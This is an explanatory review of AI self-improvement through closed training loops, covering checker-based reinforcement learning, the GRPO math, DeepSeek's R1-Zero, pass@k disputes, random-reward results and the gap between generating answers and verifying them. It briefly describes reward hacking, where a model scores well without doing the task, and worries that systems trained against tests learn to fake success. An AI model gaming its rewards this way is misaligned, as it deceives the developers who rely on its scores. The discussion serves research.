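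His next premise is that simulation cannot supply the missing data, and he gives two reasons. The more familiar is that researchers inside a data centre, human or artificial, cannot tell whether a model is getting better at something they have no access to. He cites a finding that project maintainers would reject almost half of the code that automatic graders accept on one popular benchmark. An automated researcher that changed its successor's training to make it better at politics could judge the result only by a politics test.

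The other reason, which Reed takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is more speculative, and Reed says he is not sure he understands it well. Whether a product is good depends on what millions of people choose when somebody offers it to them. Until then their preferences are not written down anywhere, so a simulator lacks the inputs, however intelligent it is. Reed compares this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning every round, and the plan is useless within minutes because the other players do not do what he imagined.

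This shows that a simulated market will contain errors, but practising in one may still be useful. Human entrepreneurs cannot know in advance what customers will want either, yet some become good at business after a handful of attempts. This suggests that skill at finding out what people want may carry over from one market to another, even if the answers differ.

If all the premises hold, an isolated system can improve only against its own tests. Its scores would keep rising and it would appear to approach superhuman ability, but it would be learning to do well on tests that are a poor measure of its performance on outside work. Reed still expects superintelligence to arrive, but slowly, as companies put models to work throughout the economy and persuade customers to share the results. A company could also build its own factories and hire workers to wear cameras, but that too would be slow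 and very expensive.

### Rewards from consequences

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, co-author of a standard reinforcement learning textbook, also want systems to learn from the world, but mainly because of where the reward comes from. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) distinguishes grounded rewards, which measure the result of an action, from human prejudgement, in which an expert rates what the system proposes before it is carried out. Rating a cake recipe after only reading it is prejudgement, and a grounded reward would come from someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty. A fitness assistant could learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and step count, and a language tutor from exam results.

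"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that prejudgement, or rating a system's outputs without observing their consequences, limits performance because the system cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. A system trained only on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by running experiments. Without such contact with the world, a system becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". A model that grades its own essays is also prejudging them, with tastes it learned from human writing, so the same limit ought to apply to it.

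Silver and Sutton do not require every reward to come from the physical world. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. They count this as experience, so mathematics supports their view as much as it supports Schaul's or Wei's.

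A grounded reward can still be a bad one. For example, a system rewarded for lowering people's resting heart rate could do so with beta blockers, heart drugs that do not make anyone fitter. Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that selects and combines signals to suit the user's goal and changes when the user is dissatisfied, so that a little human feedback steers a lot of learning. They concede that this does not guarantee the system will do what people want. They also point out that results in the physical world take time, as in drug trials, and that this delay may act as a "natural brake" on how fast AI improves itself.

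Demis Hassabis made a related point at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, in a session with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) and a World Economic Forum podcast page both have transcripts. Amodei expected models that are good at coding and AI research to help build the next generation faster. He thought models might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months, and found it hard to see the rest taking longer than a few years, although AI cannot speed up some parts of the process, such as making chips.

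Hassabis agreed that coding and mathematics were easier to automate, partly because a program can verify the output. In natural science, a researcher may not know whether a new compound or a prediction in physics is correct without an experiment, and experiments take longer. He also thought that finding a good question or hypothesis was much harder than solving an existing problem, and that models might lack one or two ingredients for it. He could "definitely see" a self-improvement loop working in coding and mathematics. He was unsure how much engineering and mathematics could solve in natural science, and how much robots and other hardware would slow the loop where it needed them.

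### Could a better learner make up the difference?

The fullest reply to the data argument is Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026). It concedes that today's algorithms would need huge amounts of data to learn every job. In the plan it describes, AI systems would first become better than people at AI research, which they can do inside a data centre, and would then find an algorithm that learns from as little data as a person does. Companies would then need only as much experience of each job as a human trainee gets, and could collect it in a few months.

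Such an algorithm might work outside the data centre even if the networks it trained there did not. Each AlphaZero network played only one game, but the same algorithm trained them all. The Transformer, the network design behind most language models, was developed for text but also handles sound and images. Forethought therefore expects a good learning algorithm to transfer, and adds that the system could test the algorithm on at least some real work, including AI research.

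These examples are not enough to support the reply. AlphaZero's algorithm transferred from chess to shogi, but it needed tens of millions of training games to learn each. An algorithm that learns efficiently from the tasks available in a data centre may learn less efficiently elsewhere, and Reed doubts that automated researchers could choose the best algorithm without testing candidates on a varied set of real problems.

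The efficiency gap is large. Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words or word fragments by adulthood, whereas the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. The ratio is somewhere between fifty thousand and a million or more. He also argues that larger models would not close it. In 2022, DeepMind researchers fitted the following formula to language models, in work known as Chinchilla:

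*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *L* is the model's prediction error, *N* is its number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text, and *E* is the error that no model can remove. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants. If a developer divides a fixed amount of computing power between *N* and *D* to minimize *L*, the parameter term is β/α times the data term. With the fitted values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the two terms together are 1.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model has no parameter term, so its data term can be 1.82 times as large for the same error. *D* can therefore shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel gives as roughly ten. The formula describes learning to predict text with one kind of algorithm, so it is evidence against scaling up current models but not against finding a different algorithm.

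Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, takes human learning as proof that a better algorithm is possible. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a Transformer news article that presents both sides, gives the example of driving. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, many orders of magnitude less than the self-driving company Waymo needed. The example proves that efficient learning can exist, but not that automated researchers would quickly find an algorithm for it. Patel has used the AI companies' own behaviour as evidence that they are not close to one. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) wrote that if a human-like learner were near, the "whole approach of training on verifiable outcomes is doomed". He acknowledges in later essays that the companies have a reason to continue in the meantime, because they pay for training once and spread the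 cost over billions of sessions, so very inefficient learning can still be profitable.

Forethought expects data to slow progress in other ways. Companies can now improve their data by hiring experts or adapting software that people have built. Once models are better than the experts, companies will have to make better examples than any that exist, which is harder. New techniques also arrive without the millions of tutorials and code samples that taught models the old ones, so a model may understand its own inventions poorly.

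Forethought argues that such handicaps would not stop progress from accelerating, because they apply equally at every step. For example, if successive improvements that would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months each take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each still takes half as long as the one before. This depends on the handicap staying the same size. If the improvements instead took 1, 2 and 4 times as long, each would take 12 months.

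Reed also questions whether AI research is as easy to automate as the plan assumes. He told Transformer that the work consists of many skills people learn through experience, such as judging which experiments are worth running and operating very large computer clusters. He thinks that even if every employee at the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, gathering enough data would take months, the first attempt to learn from it would fail, and such delays would add several years to the process. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, said that a shortage of human experts limits production, and that anyone who goes too fast will "just produce slop". He was describing current methods and thought this could change.

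Patel hopes that models will learn from deployment. They already learn quickly within a session but lose most of it afterwards. One remedy, which does not require a checker, is to train the model to make the predictions it would have made with the whole session in context. A more speculative one is for the model to build simulations of the work it has seen and practise in them offline. He imagines a user giving a thumbs up or down after a week of work, and the model keeping what it learned if the user approves. Most of the training would happen inside the model, but the work and the verdict would still come from outside. The code editor Cursor already does something simpler by training its autocomplete on which suggestions users accept, over 400 million requests a day, but every user is teaching it the same narrow skill.

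### Where the views part

The disagreement between those who think a closed loop is enough, those who look to cheap outside checks and those who look to real-world results comes down to several questions of fact:

1. Does skill that a model gains against automatic checkers carry over to work that no program can check? Reed's first premise fails if it carries over widely.
2. Where there is no program, can a model judge answers better than it produces them? A closed loop cannot get far beyond mathematics and code unless it can.
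3. How much work can people, or models, make checkable by preparing tests and marking schemes? Wei's view allows the range to keep growing, whereas Reed expects the new checks to measure the appearance of success.
4. Do the tasks that a model sets for itself go on teaching it, or does it stop learning after a few rounds?
5. When a system trains hard against a score, does its performance outside the test rise along with the score, and for how long?
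6. Can AI systems in a data centre find a learning algorithm that needs as little data as a person does, and can they recognise it without trying it on real work?
7. Once a company has such an algorithm, would collecting the outside data take months or years? Forethought and Reed both expect that some outside data will be necessary, so much of their dispute is about this delay.

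## What training against automatic checkers has shown

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic checker scores a language model's outputs, the closest equivalent to the rules of Go that scored AlphaGo Zero's games. By December 2025, RLVR had become what the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### One round of training

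Suppose a model is asked for the sum of the first 100 odd numbers, and the answer key gives 10,000. The model writes 16 solutions, choosing words with some randomness so that the solutions differ. Each contains some working and a final answer in a marked place. A program scores each solution 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise, regardless of the working. Training then makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in the correct solutions more likely and every token in the incorrect ones less likely, and the updated model moves to the next question.

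The size of each adjustment depends on the algorithm. A common choice in open research is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, GRPO samples a group of *G* answers and adjusts the model to increase this quantity, averaged over questions:

(1/*G*) Σᵢ [ min(*ρ*ᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(*ρ*ᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*ᵢ) − β*D*ᵢ ]

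*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, and *A*ᵢ, the advantage, measures how much better that answer did than the model's other attempts at the same question. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero.

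The ratio *ρ*ᵢ is the probability that the model now gives to answer *i*, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the answer. It starts at 1. The clip function limits the ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Once the model has made a good answer more than 1 + ε times as likely, making it even likelier does not increase the objective, which limits how much one lucky batch can change the model. *D*ᵢ measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself. It equals *s*ᵢ − log *s*ᵢ − 1, where *s*ᵢ is the reference copy's probability for the answer divided by the current model's. *D*ᵢ is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The constant β sets the weight of the drift penalty.

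GRPO's predecessor, PPO, needs a second network, about the same size as the model being trained, to predict how well each answer will do. GRPO instead compares each answer with the model's other attempts, which saves much of that memory. In GRPO's first use, the rewards still came from a learned reward model, but DeepSeek switched to fixed rules for its later reasoning models.

### How little a verdict tells the learner

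A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, and usually much less. If a proportion *p* of attempts succeed, the average information in a verdict is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The average information from a pass/fail check reaches one bit per attempt when half the attempts succeed. When 1% succeed, it is about 0.08 bits. Each success then provides 6.6 bits but is rare, while each failure provides only about 0.014 bits because it was expected. At that rate, about 85% of groups of 16 attempts would contain no success.

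The solution being checked may run to thousands of tokens, and training applies the same advantage to all of them. Karpathy objected to this in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A model may try several wrong approaches before it reaches the right answer, and training then makes those approaches more likely too. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person who had solved the problem would review the work to decide which parts had helped.

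The noise partly averages out. A bad step that usually leads to a wrong answer will appear in more failures than successes, so training will discourage it more often than reinforce it. This takes a very large number of attempts, and training does not correct bad habits that never affect the final answer. Scoring each step would give the model more to learn from, but Karpathy said that nobody has an obvious automatic way to give partial credit, whereas matching a final answer is trivial. Despite his criticism of reinforcement learning, he thought it better than the pure imitation that came before it.

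### From STaR to R1-Zero

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described an early version of the loop that did not use reinforcement learning in the strict sense. The researchers started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and a set of questions with known answers. They showed the model about ten worked examples, had it write out its reasoning for every question, and kept the reasoning that led to the right answer. They then trained the original model on this reasoning, had the improved model attempt the questions again, and repeated the process until the scores stopped rising.

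Scores stopped rising because the model learned only from questions it could already answer. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the right answer to each question it had failed, asked it to reason towards that answer, and trained it on this reasoning as if it had produced it without the hint. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday life, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples alone and 60.0% after training on the answers alone. It scored 68.8% after the loop without hints and 72.5% with them. GPT-3, which is 30 times larger, scored 73.0% after training on the answers alone. On grade-school word problems, the loop raised the model's score only from 3.1% to 10.7%, and the model found usable solutions to fewer than 30% of the training problems.

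The loop also needed a model that could already do better than chance, and the older GPT-2 could not get started even on arithmetic. It let in bad reasoning too, since a guess on a five-choice question is right a fifth of the time. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more randomly to collect more solutions, they got more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

DeepSeek ran the loop on a far larger scale in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which began as a base model, trained only to continue text, with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to imitate. Half of its reward was for a correct answer and half was for putting the working and the answer in the right places. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each.

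Over 10,400 steps, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human entrant's score. (Some early accounts, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give the final score as 71.0%.) A majority vote over repeated attempts raised the score to 86.7%. The answers grew longer throughout training, and the model began to check its work and try alternatives, although the reward did not explicitly include either behavior. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length late in the run, answer length and scores both jumped.

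R1-Zero reached a rating of 1,444 on the competitive programming site Codeforces, ahead of about 80% of human competitors. Its successor R1, which had further training of several kinds, reached 2,029, ahead of about 96%. R1 improved much less at ordinary software engineering, such as fixing bugs in existing projects. DeepSeek attributes this to slow tests, which kept it from running large-scale reinforcement learning on these tasks. Wei's verifier's law predicts this, since fast checking is one of its conditions.

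The strongest commercial models are harder to learn from, partly because the laboratories are "fairly closed", as Karpathy told Patel. A company that changes a model's size, training text and rewards at once also cannot easily tell which change produced a gain. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Dylan Patel and AJ, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that when OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn GPT-4o into o1, the largest gains came in subjects with checkable answers. This fits the R1-Zero results, but it does not show how much of the gain came from the checker.

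### What people supplied

R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in its training run. At one bit each, the verdicts on whether they were correct carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte, which is too little to have taught the model mathematics from scratch. Most of the content came from the model's own attempts, which it could write because it had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek says this text included a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

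People supplied nearly all the questions, answers and tests. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 26,000 mathematics problems with reference answers, 17,000 programming-competition problems, 8,000 bugs from real software projects with tests that a fix must pass, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, some of them generated by a program. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to check whether they were correct.

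For about 7,700 competition problems whose official tests were not public, DeepSeek had one of its earlier models write programs that produced candidate tests. It discarded any test that a known correct solution failed, then chose tests that caught known incorrect solutions. This let DeepSeek check answers to more problems with little human effort, but the filter relied on solutions that human competitors had already written to the same problems. For a problem that nobody had solved, DeepSeek would have had no solutions to check the tests against.

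Alibaba managed with fewer questions, using under 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in one stage of training its Qwen model, according to Patel and AJ. But each pair had to be new to the model and as hard as it could handle, and the set had to cover a broad mix of subjects. Finding such questions took a lot of filtering and computation. AI companies also recruit people with doctorates to write questions that are hard enough.

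DeepSeek fixed R1-Zero's questions and rules in advance, and the model learned from its own attempts. The loop was closed in that sense, but it could not have continued indefinitely. As a model improves, it gets more of its questions right on every attempt and learns nothing more from those questions, so a person or a system has to supply harder ones.

### New ability or easier access?

Two-thirds of a megabyte of verdicts can raise a score by more than 60 points, so perhaps the model already had the ability and training only brought it out. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each question. They measured pass@*k*, the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in *k* attempts. A model that solves a question 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it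 at least once in 256 attempts.

Yue and colleagues compared several open models, most with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after training against checkers in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the untrained versions caught up and then did better. On one set of science and mathematics problems, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts per problem. They concluded that this training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve at all.

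A lucky guess could produce the same pattern in mathematics, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On grade-school problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time, the untrained model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it answered, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the untrained model had one for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6, so the untrained models were evidently not just guessing.

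The result is less solid than it looked. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) re-examined nine public models trained against checkers, including four that Yue and colleagues used as evidence. The scores at 100 and 101 attempts come from nearly the same answers, so separate error bars at each point cannot show that the two curves cross. With a test designed for the whole curve, only one of the nine models narrowly showed a lead with few attempts and a loss with many, and none did after a correction for multiple tests.

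The limit on answer length also mattered, because a short limit made the trained model look better by comparison. Untrained models tend to ramble, and an answer that reaches the limit before it gets to a conclusion counts as wrong. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, one untrained model was cut off in 30.6% of its answers, against 12.2% for the trained version. On the same questions, the curves did not cross at 8,000 tokens, seemed to cross at 16,000, and crossed with statistical support only at 32,000.

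Yang then ran a cleaner comparison on 1,060 competition problems from outside the main training set, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their untrained versions at somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts. The results did not support a loss for two models with 7 billion parameters. Yang also trained a small mathematics model in four separate runs, and all four resulting models fell behind at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. A version that learned by imitating written solutions stayed ahead at every number of attempts.

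One untrained model solved two AIME problems equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, it solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none, which does not fit the idea that training simply sharpens what a model already does well. The success rate rose several-fold on most of the hard problems, but on 2% to 3% of those the untrained model had solved, the trained model gave the same wrong answer almost every time. These problems accounted for all of the later loss. Training against a checker can therefore entrench an error that the checker never rewarded. When the model gives the same wrong answer on all 16 attempts at a problem, it gets no signal to change its answer.

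Whether any of this counts as new ability depends partly on how many attempts the model is allowed. Yue and colleagues concede that with enough attempts even random typing would produce a correct solution, so they test what a model can do in a few hundred, a practical number for a developer. For Gwern's loop, a rise from one success in a million attempts to one in a thousand would be enough. An experiment that stops at 256 attempts cannot detect such a change, and neither Yue nor Yang tested a loop in which one generation's solutions train the next.

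A model's range clearly expands when it trains on a stronger model's solutions, which teach it to solve problems it could not solve before. The new ability comes from outside the student, but not necessarily from people. DeepSeek trained smaller models on solutions from R1, which had itself improved by training against checkers. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* notes that these smaller models did better than they would have with the same reinforcement learning. Nearly all the controlled evidence comes from small models, and some researchers blame the losses in range after training against checkers on runs that stopped too early. The evidence may therefore not apply to a model a hundred times larger after a much longer run.

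### Gains from random rewards

Surprisingly, random rewards improved a model's test score in one experiment. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, summarises the dispute over this result. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of Alibaba's mathematics models, with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. Its score on a test of 500 competition problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Judged by the score alone, random rewards appeared nearly three-quarters as effective as correct ones.

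The effect did not carry over to other families of models. Llama, from Meta, and OLMo2, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse. The effect also largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the Qwen model. This suggests that Qwen may have seen the original test before. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen completed 54.6% of the 500 problems, while a Llama model of similar size completed 3.8%. On a test that Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards produced steady gains.

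Another explanation is GRPO's clipping. Random rewards should push any habit up as often as down, but their effects do not cancel exactly because the clip function treats increases and decreases differently once a probability has moved outside the allowed range. On this account, the small remainder strengthened the model's existing habit of reasoning in computer code, which helps with these problems. Critics reply that the remainder is too small to explain the gains, and that random rewards can also help other models if they are strong enough.

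*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) agrees that clipping matters but argues that it mainly affects how varied a model's answers are. Training with random rewards changes that variety, but the model learns nothing from the reward. The paper also disputes that memorised questions explain its own results, because none of its training data appears among the listed sources for Qwen's mathematics models. It acknowledges that Alibaba's report on those models admits possible contamination in the data behind the standard test, so this argument does not rule out contamination of the test itself.

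*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens, either alone or with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The results differed sharply between the two conditions, so the instruction supplied information that the rewards did not. Such an instruction can call up useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then happen to reinforce.

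*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, settings and models. A developer who sees a model's score rise in a closed loop cannot assume that the verifier's verdicts contributed to the rise. Repeating the run with a random reward would show how much of the gain occurs without correct verdicts. In the Qwen experiment, the gain beyond that from random rewards was 7.7 points, which is a better estimate of what correct verdicts contributed on that test than the full 29.1. The estimate would be different for a model without Qwen's training history.

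### Does the skill carry over?

It is well established that training on some problems can improve a model's results on others in the same subject. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning used only step-by-step solutions to questions related to two English-language mathematics sets, yet the model's scores on two Chinese sets rose from 73.2% to 79.6% and from 84.6% to 88.8%. The reward came from a learned model, so this is only indirect evidence about automatic checkers. After practice at adding shorter numbers, STaR's model correctly added many nine- and ten-digit numbers that were not in its training data.

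The question that separates Reed from the AI companies is whether the skill reaches work that no program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* includes a fairly direct test, because DeepSeek measured the model that became R1 at each stage of its training. The first reinforcement-learning stage used checkable reasoning tasks, with an added reward for keeping to one language. These are the scores just before and just after it:

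| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 57.5 | 63.5 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 6.7 | 25.6 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 17.8 | 28.2 |
| IF-Eval (following explicit instructions) | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests, judged by a model) | 50.1 | 55.8 |
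| ArenaHard (difficult user requests, judged by a model) | 77.0 | 73.2 |

Scores in mathematics and programming improved a lot. Instruction-following hardly changed, and of the two tests of general helpfulness, one rose and the other fell. DeepSeek takes this to mean that the training had limited influence on tests that depend on users' preferences. Factual recall also improved, though checking mathematics answers can hardly have taught the model new facts. More likely, the model got better at using facts it already had, or recovered some of what it had lost in an earlier stage of imitation. R1-Zero's score of 30.3 supports the second explanation, since that model skipped the imitation stage.

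This supports Reed's premise, but not strongly, because it comes from one model and one stage of training, on questions from four subjects, and the companies are betting on many more kinds of environment. Patel and AJ give a small example on the other side. OpenAI's o3 can work out where a photograph was taken by zooming in, running calculations and reasoning about what it finds, though nobody explicitly trained it to do this. But a program could check that answer too, so the example shows only that a skill can spread to an untrained task, not that it can spread to a task a program can't check.

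R1 eventually became much better at general requests. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 in a later stage, when DeepSeek added reward models trained to recognize helpful replies. These learned from 66,000 pairs of responses, and another DeepSeek model chose the better response in each pair. DeepSeek used their rewards only for the last 400 steps of that stage, because it found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended.

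## Can a model judge its answers better than it produces them?

DeepSeek had answer keys and tests for the first stage of R1's training, but needed a learned judge for the rest. A closed loop also lacks answer keys and tests for most kinds of work, and its only judge is the model itself. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang et al., 2025) formally defines the generation–verification gap and measures it in more than twenty language models.

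### The gap, defined

In self-grading, the generator *G* and the verifier *V* are the same model. For a question *x*, the generator writes an answer *y* with probability *G*(*y*|*x*). The true quality *u* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *J*(*G*) is the average of *u* over all questions and answers, which here is the generator's accuracy.

The verifier has no access to *u*. It scores each answer, and a rule *w* converts the score into a weight. The simplest rule gives a weight of 1 to answers above some threshold and 0 to the rest, which amounts to throwing the rest away. Rescaling the weighted probabilities so that they add up to 1 gives a new distribution, *G*ʷ:

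*G*ʷ(*y*|*x*) ∝ *G*(*y*|*x*) · *w*(*x*,*y*)

The gap is the improvement from filtering alone, before any training:

gap(*G*,*V*) = *J*(*G*ʷ) − *J*(*G*)

Training then teaches the model to write answers like the filtered ones. If the new model's accuracy is within ε of theirs, the gain in round *n* is at least the gap minus that error:

*J*(*G*ₙ₊₁) − *J*(*G*ₙ) ≥ gap(*G*ₙ,*V*) − ε

Song and colleagues illustrate the definition with a word problem. Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, so she earns $10. A model answers five times and gets $10, $10, $6, $10 and $8, so 60% of its answers are correct. The verifier accepts the first two answers. It rejects the $6 answer, and it rejects the third $10 answer because it wrongly marks the first step as an error. It accepts the $8 answer, whose working includes a $2 bonus that isn't in the question. Two of the three accepted answers are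 correct, so accuracy among accepted answers is 66.7% and the gap is 6.7 percentage points.

A little algebra shows when the gap is positive. For a single question,

gap = covariance of *w* and *u* / mean of *w*

In the babysitting example, the mean weight is 0.6, the mean quality is 0.6 and the mean of their product is 0.4. The covariance is 0.4 − 0.36 = 0.04, and dividing by 0.6 gives 0.067 again. So filtering helps as long as the verifier accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. Even a poor judge that accepts 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones is good enough. A model that gets 90% of its answers right and approves all of them has no gap. A model that gives the same answer every time also has no gap, because there is nothing to choose between.

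A generator that is 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, however good the verifier. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible. In the example, the gain is 6.7 points out of a possible 40, so the relative gap is about 17%.

### What the 2024 models could do

Song and colleagues tested base models released in 2023 and 2024, mainly on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. The researchers tried several ways of getting these judgments. In the multiple-choice version, they compared the probabilities the model gave to "Correct" and "Incorrect". In another, the model wrote out its reasons and then gave a score from 1 to 10. In a third, it compared answers in pairs until one remained.

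With the 1-to-10 score, the relative gap grew with the compute used in pre-training. Among Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 models, it rose, with one dip, from about zero for the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) to 15% for the largest (72 billion). The gap in percentage points showed no such trend. Filtering raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 74.6% to only about 77%. The relative gap also did not grow reliably with size in models trained further to follow instructions, which are the kind people use.

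Song and colleagues' results are less clear than their conclusion that small models cannot improve themselves. A half-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model gained 4.6 points when it judged its answers by multiple choice, from a starting accuracy of 26.2%. But the method was erratic. With the same threshold, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model gained 7.4 points and the 14-billion-parameter one lost 5.6.

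They also separated the two roles by having Qwen-2 models judge one another's answers. These are the changes in accuracy on the word problems, in percentage points, with the 1-to-10 score:

| Generator (accuracy before filtering) | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B (26.2%) | +0.6 | +2.4 | +5.1 | +21.6 |
| 1.5B (48.8%) | +0.1 | +2.8 | +3.8 | +15.1 |
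| 7B (76.4%) | −1.4 | +1.6 | +2.0 | +5.3 |
| 72B (81.7%) | −3.1 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +2.3 |

A stronger verifier widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it, because a better generator's remaining errors are harder to spot. In a closed loop, each model judges itself, as on the diagonal of this table. The gains there were between 0.6 and 2.8 points, and the largest model did no better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The big gains came from using a much stronger model as the judge, which isn't possible for the best model available.

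The results also depended on the task. Sudoku is Wei's first example of a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check, so Song and colleagues tried 288 small puzzles on a 4-by-4 grid. Only a few of the largest models gained anything from checking their own solutions. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model improved from 8.8% to about 26%, while the 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing. A short program can check such a grid instantly, but a language model must have learned how to check it. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had seen many marked mathematics solutions in their training text but very few marked sudoku solutions.

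On trivia questions, nearly every gap was within a point or two of zero. Song and colleagues reason that a model can neither state nor recognise a fact it does not know. *The Future of Facts* (2026), however, disputes that factual questions have no gap.

### Why the gains run out

When Song and colleagues repeated the loop with Qwen-1.5 models, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate in models of different sizes. They describe this as consistent with earlier work such as *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Yuan and colleagues, in which a model scored its own answers and trained on the ones it preferred, but note that the earlier studies did not separate the benefit of filtering from other effects of training. Such an effect appeared in their own first round, when two models improved by more than the gap because they also learned to put the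 final answer in the expected format.

Some simple arithmetic explains most of the saturation. Suppose that a share *p* of the answers are right, and that the verifier accepts right answers at rate *t* and wrong ones at rate *f*. Of all the answers, a share *pt* are right and accepted, and (1 − *p*)*f* are wrong and accepted. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that an accepted answer is right:

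*p*′/(1 − *p*′) = (*t*/*f*) · *p*/(1 − *p*)

Filtering therefore multiplies the odds of being right by *t*/*f*. If the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the multiplier is 4.5, which raises an accuracy of 30% to 66% but an accuracy of 1% to only 4%. So the verifier helps on problems the model can nearly do, but it barely helps on those the model almost never solves, which are the ones it would have to learn from to keep advancing. In Gwern's loop, the model might find a solution once in a million attempts. For half the accepted answers to be right, the verifier would have to accept wrong answers a million times less often than right ones. A proof checker can do that, but no language model has come close in the experiments here.

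(The formula describes a pool of answers to many questions. Filtering a pool also removes more of the hard questions than the easy ones, so some of the rise in accuracy comes from keeping easier questions. Song and colleagues avoid this by weighting answers within each question.)

The gain from a second round depends on whether the verifier's errors are random or fixed. If its errors were independent each time, every round would multiply the odds by 4.5, and accuracy would go from 30% to 66%, then 90%, then 98%. If it always gives the same verdict on the same answer, accuracy stays at 66%. The verifier accepts every answer that survived the first round, including the wrong ones, so both *t* and *f* are now 1.

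Language models seem to be much closer to the second case. Song and colleagues had models judge each answer 64 times, and for most answers the larger models gave nearly the same verdict every time. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) calls *f* the verifier's blind-spot rate and makes the same argument about a small model whose answers a verifier screens before they become training data. The training signal depends only on the verifier, so the process removes the errors that the verifier can detect and keeps the rest.

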